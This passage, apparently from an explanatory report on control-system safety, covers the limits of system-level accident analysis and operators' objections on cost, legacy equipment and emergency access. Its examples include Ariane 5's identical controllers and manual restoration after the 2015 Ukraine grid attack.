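Analysing the whole system also has limits. Someone has to decide where the system ends, and Dobbe accepts that designers will not control every condition that could lead to an accident. Barrett and colleagues demonstrate their method on a hypothetical intelligence agency. The example shows how to apply the method but does not measure how many accidents it would prevent. The practical advice for the city is to start with the harm, such as a blocked ambulance, and work back to the controls needed to prevent it.

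### Cost, old equipment and emergencies

Operators have reasons to resist many of these measures. Bertrand Ricque, a French engineer quoted in the thread that Holloway joined, described a plant technician whose manager wants to reuse existing equipment because every new type adds to the cost of spare parts. Some plant owners also object that certified safety equipment performs worse than what they already have. This objection has some merit if the equipment stays where it is, because its record then comes from the setting in which it is used. Ricque suspected that some owners would later use the same argument to justify moving it.

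A backup controller of a different design adds to the cost of spare parts and gives staff more equipment to understand. Two identical controllers are cheaper to maintain, but a single software fault can stop both, as happened with the inertial reference systems on Ariane 5. Owners can reasonably limit the expense of a different design to equipment that could injure someone.

Old equipment often cannot check passwords or run a detector. Instead of replacing it, owners can sometimes put a separate device in front of it that checks who is connecting and which commands they may send. Disconnecting the equipment can be even cheaper, as French shopkeepers found after the refrigeration attacks, but it has a continuing cost if staff then have to visit each site, for example to retime signals.

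Emergency access is the hardest of these objections to answer, because controls meant to keep intruders out can also delay engineers. In the British flight plan failure, for example, the engineer had to travel to the site to restart the hardware. One solution is an emergency account that works immediately, alerts other staff when it is used, and expires after a few hours. Attackers will look for such an account, so it should not work from the open internet.

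Manual controls on site avoid that problem. After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. The power companies could do this because they still had switches that worked without the computers and people who knew how to use them.
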